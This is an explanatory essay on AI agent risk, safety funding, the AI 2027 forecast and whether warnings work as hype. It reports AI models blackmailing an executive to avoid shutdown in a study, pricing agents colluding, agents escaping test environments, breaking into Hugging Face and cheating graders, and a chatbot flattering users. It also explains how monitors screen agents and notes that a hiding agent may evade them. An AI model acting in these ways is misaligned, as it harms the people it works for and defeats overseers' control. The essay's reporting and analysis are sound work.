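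An agent can also pursue a goal that nobody gave it. In June 2025, Anthropic researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had left the agent few other ways to stay in operation, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often agents would do this in ordinary offices.

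AI agents that behave well on their own may still fail when they interact. For example, two shops' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without either owner asking for it, and neither owner would find a fault by testing only their own agent. Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion in a February 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on the subject.

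Long tasks are hard to supervise because people read slowly. If an agent takes 10,000 actions overnight and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, checking them all takes 83 hours. Researchers are therefore developing monitors, often other AI models, that read the record and pass suspicious actions to a person. Suppose one of the 10,000 actions is harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The reviewer then has about 101 actions to check, which takes 50 minutes, and there is a 95% chance that the harmful one is among them. The reviewer still has to recognise it, and a monitor may do much worse against an agent that hides what it is doing. So researchers also work on containment, running the agent on an isolated computer with access only to what the task requires.

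### Who changed the subject?

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework illustrates the shift. The company stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability and said it would handle it through its usage rules instead. It added several topics for further research, including long-range autonomy, models that hide their abilities and models that undermine safeguards.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on behalf of more than 30 governments. It concluded that agents carry more risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the same title. It also found that current techniques make failures rarer, but not rare enough for high-stakes uses. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities, came out in July with a companion report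 on agents. The companion report's ten principles include giving an agent as little access as possible, keeping groups of agents stable and making sure people can interrupt them.

Industry promises probably didn't start safety research on agents. In November 2023, ten months before Benioff promised a billion agents, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked researchers for better tests of what language-model agents could do in the real world. Safety researchers had worried about agents long before that. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper with Dario Amodei as first author, is largely about a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner. Researchers then focused on text for a few years because of chatbots, and returned to agents when the first ones built on language models appeared.

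The funders supported this research before agents worked well, which suggests that expectations drove their decisions. But these expectations were mostly the researchers' own, extrapolated from the early agents of 2023. The industry's promises in 2024 and 2025 may have made the research easier to justify to a government or a university.

### How much money goes to safety?

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. Its call covered 21 areas, including tests of whether developers can control a model that is trying to evade them. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended.

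Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend $40 million on capital projects roughly every half-hour. Comparing that with grants is unfair, because grants pay mostly for people, while much of the capital spending is on chips for serving customers. Companies also do a lot of safety research themselves, and they generally don't publish what it costs. Even they might struggle to calculate it, because teaching an agent to do what its user meant makes it both safer and a better product.

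The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. That figure predates most work on language-model agents, and it counts every paper equally, though papers vary greatly in cost and importance.

Companies have made promises about safety spending too. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to that share. Outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because it didn't publish how it divided its computing power.

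### A forecast with dates

Safety researchers also make promises in the sense used here. They gain grants and audiences when people are alarmed about advanced AI, and they publish forecasts partly to win support for precautions. Unlike companies, they usually hope the worst of their forecasts won't come true.

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and was prepared to lose his shares in the company rather than sign an agreement not to criticise it. *AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. In 2025, agents are unreliable personal assistants, while better ones begin to change programming. By early 2026, the best agent is like "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". In 2027, agents take over AI research itself, and superintelligence follows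 within months. The scenario has one ending in which superintelligence kills everyone and another in which people slow down in time.

| What the scenario and its supporting forecasts predicted | For when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that run errands are on sale but struggle to win users | Mid-2025 | Correct |
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, is 85% | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
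| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0–2 months, on the authors' estimate |
| China begins to nationalise its AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year | 2026 | More than $67 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate |
| AI makes work on AI software 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | METR found overall progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before |
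| Agents complete three-week programming tasks 80% of the time | End of 2026 | Close to one day's work in November |

This is a good record on agents, and much better than that of the executives who promised a digital workforce for 2025. The largest miss is in the last row, where public models are about 15 months behind the forecast if METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds. The row above it is less precise than it looks, because AI probably explains most but not all of the speed-up at Anthropic.

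AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. It also acknowledged an error in a graph it had shared. METR's time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the group's model implied. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave an estimate of 70–90% as of August 2026.

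Their expected dates have moved both ways. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work, by 2028. By January 2026 he had moved that date to the end of 2030. His co-author Eli Lifland's date moved from 2031 to 2035. Newspapers reported that the group had postponed the end of the world. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that the group had never been confident of 2027. That is true, but readers were likely to remember the year in the scenario's title. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier.

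In the same update they decided to forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. They had previously been unclear about this. The change, which in van Lente's terms qualifies the promise, makes the forecasts easier to interpret but also harder to prove wrong, since the forecasters could attribute a late arrival to regulation or a voluntary delay.

### Who acted on it

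Almost a million people visited the website of the AI 2027 scenario within a few weeks. Millions have since read it, including JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In May 2025 an interviewer asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Kokotajlo and colleagues had described a race with China that ends in disaster, but Vance still saw the race as a reason not to stop. A warning about a race may even encourage one if readers believe the claims about how powerful the winner will be.

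Other forecasters and researchers have used the forecast more visibly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey designed partly to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Gan used the group's figures in his model of racing laboratories. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. By then his group had published a second scenario, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The forecast has won attention, but there is little evidence that it has changed a law or a company's plans.

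### Should people build fully autonomous agents?

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued in February 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous AI agents. They used research papers and companies' marketing to sort agents by how much control the user gives up, from programs that only process text to systems that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They argued that the risks to people grow with each step and outweigh the benefits at the last one. One of their examples is from 1980, when American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people checked other warning systems and found no sign of an attack.

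A ban would need a clearer boundary. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, usually within limits, but it is often unclear whether those limits will hold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her colleagues had written their paper.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change than the forecasters do. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect people to control AI much as they control other dangerous machinery, and many future jobs to consist of supervising it. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by training alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from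 a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defences such as email filters and into helping society recover from failures.

The slow adoption of agents since then supports them, and their advice on defences is sensible even if they are wrong about speed. But slow adoption gives less protection than they hoped. In 2026, agents in a developer's test attacked organisations that hadn't adopted them but had computers the agents could reach.

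### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Some scholars of hype think that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied company websites, statements by 17 prominent figures and 86 *New York Times* articles from the first two years of ChatGPT. He argues that talk of apocalypse and talk of salvation both make chatbots seem enormously powerful. He also notes that no company paused after the 2023 open letters about pausing AI and the risk of extinction.

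In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a related argument about "deep hype", his term for promises so vast and distant that nobody can check them. He counts extinction among its "wishful worries", David Brock's phrase for problems it would be nice to have. Amodei's warning that agents could take over the internet would fit this account, since it implies that the agents work.

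The mechanism is plausible and doesn't require anyone to be insincere, but it explains some of the people involved better than others. Bareis's 17 figures include Altman and Musk, who sell AI, but also Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who built their reputations on research. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Belsunces Gonçalves's description also fits *AI 2027* poorly, since its forecasters gave dates and numbers and then published their misses.

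The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence against both papers. Capable agents escaped test environments and cheated the programs that graded them, as safety researchers had warned they would. If anything, the official warning was too mild. In February, five months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Bengio and colleagues still thought that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

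These events confirm the warnings about containment more than those about AI with goals of its own. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued anything beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The events also can't settle whether AI might cause human extinction. Companies can benefit from the warnings they give even when those warnings are correct.

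### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus is a rare test of the idea that talking about danger attracts investors, because the company wrote it to sell shares and had to list the dangers in it. If the idea is right, Anthropic had good reason to discuss those dangers at length.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Mills put the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

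Mowshowitz read the same document and came to the opposite conclusion. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats giving AI the right goals as a fairly ordinary problem, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

Mowshowitz's reading is more useful because a page count includes everything from staff turnover to unused data centres. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. Someone who believed that and thought it attracted buyers would be unlikely to put it among the legal warnings. But lawyers list serious risks whether they attract buyers or repel them, so the risk section is weak evidence in either direction.

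The founders had more freedom in their letter to shareholders, where they wrote of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay observes that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. Here, mentioning the danger does help to sell the company, but in terms so general that they are unlikely to frighten anyone.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raises the question of how lawyers would word the risk of human extinction. Admitting that risk does surprisingly little harm to a company's share price, because an investor who fears extinction gains nothing by buying another company's shares, which would also be worthless. A disaster that ruined only Anthropic would matter far more to its share price, and some of the company's less dramatic warnings are about that kind of disaster. Nolan reports that Anthropic told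 investors its ability to measure how well its models are aligned with its intentions "may decline", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

Anthropic's attitude to safety has also cost it business. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute wasn't about extinction, but marketing alone is a poor explanation for how the company behaved. It is also a poor explanation for comments by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The State of AI, a website that argues talk of extinction has helped Anthropic stand out from its rivals, quotes him as saying in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning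 superintelligence.

### Which harms lose attention?

Bareis writes that talk of apocalypse silenced questions about who owns AI models and data, and drew attention away from misinformation. Belsunces Gonçalves says the same of algorithmic bias, environmental damage and lost jobs. Neither measured this effect. Bareis chose articles about what chatbots could do and what famous people said about them, so his sample can't show whether newspapers were writing less about bias than before, and Belsunces Gonçalves describes his paper as theoretical.

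Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of the claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned people more anyway. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but weaker evidence about laboratories and funders, because they have to divide up fixed budgets.

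The focus on agents may have most clearly drawn companies' attention away from harmful text. Ten days after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, it released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed their delusions. It withdrew the update within days and admitted that it hadn't tested specifically for flattery before release. The old framework probably wouldn't have caught the problem, because its persuasion tests measured whether a model could change people's minds, not whether it agreed with them too readily. There is also no sign that OpenAI had moved the people who might have written a flattery test to work on agents. But hundreds of millions of people were talking to ChatGPT every week, and few of them had ever used an agent.
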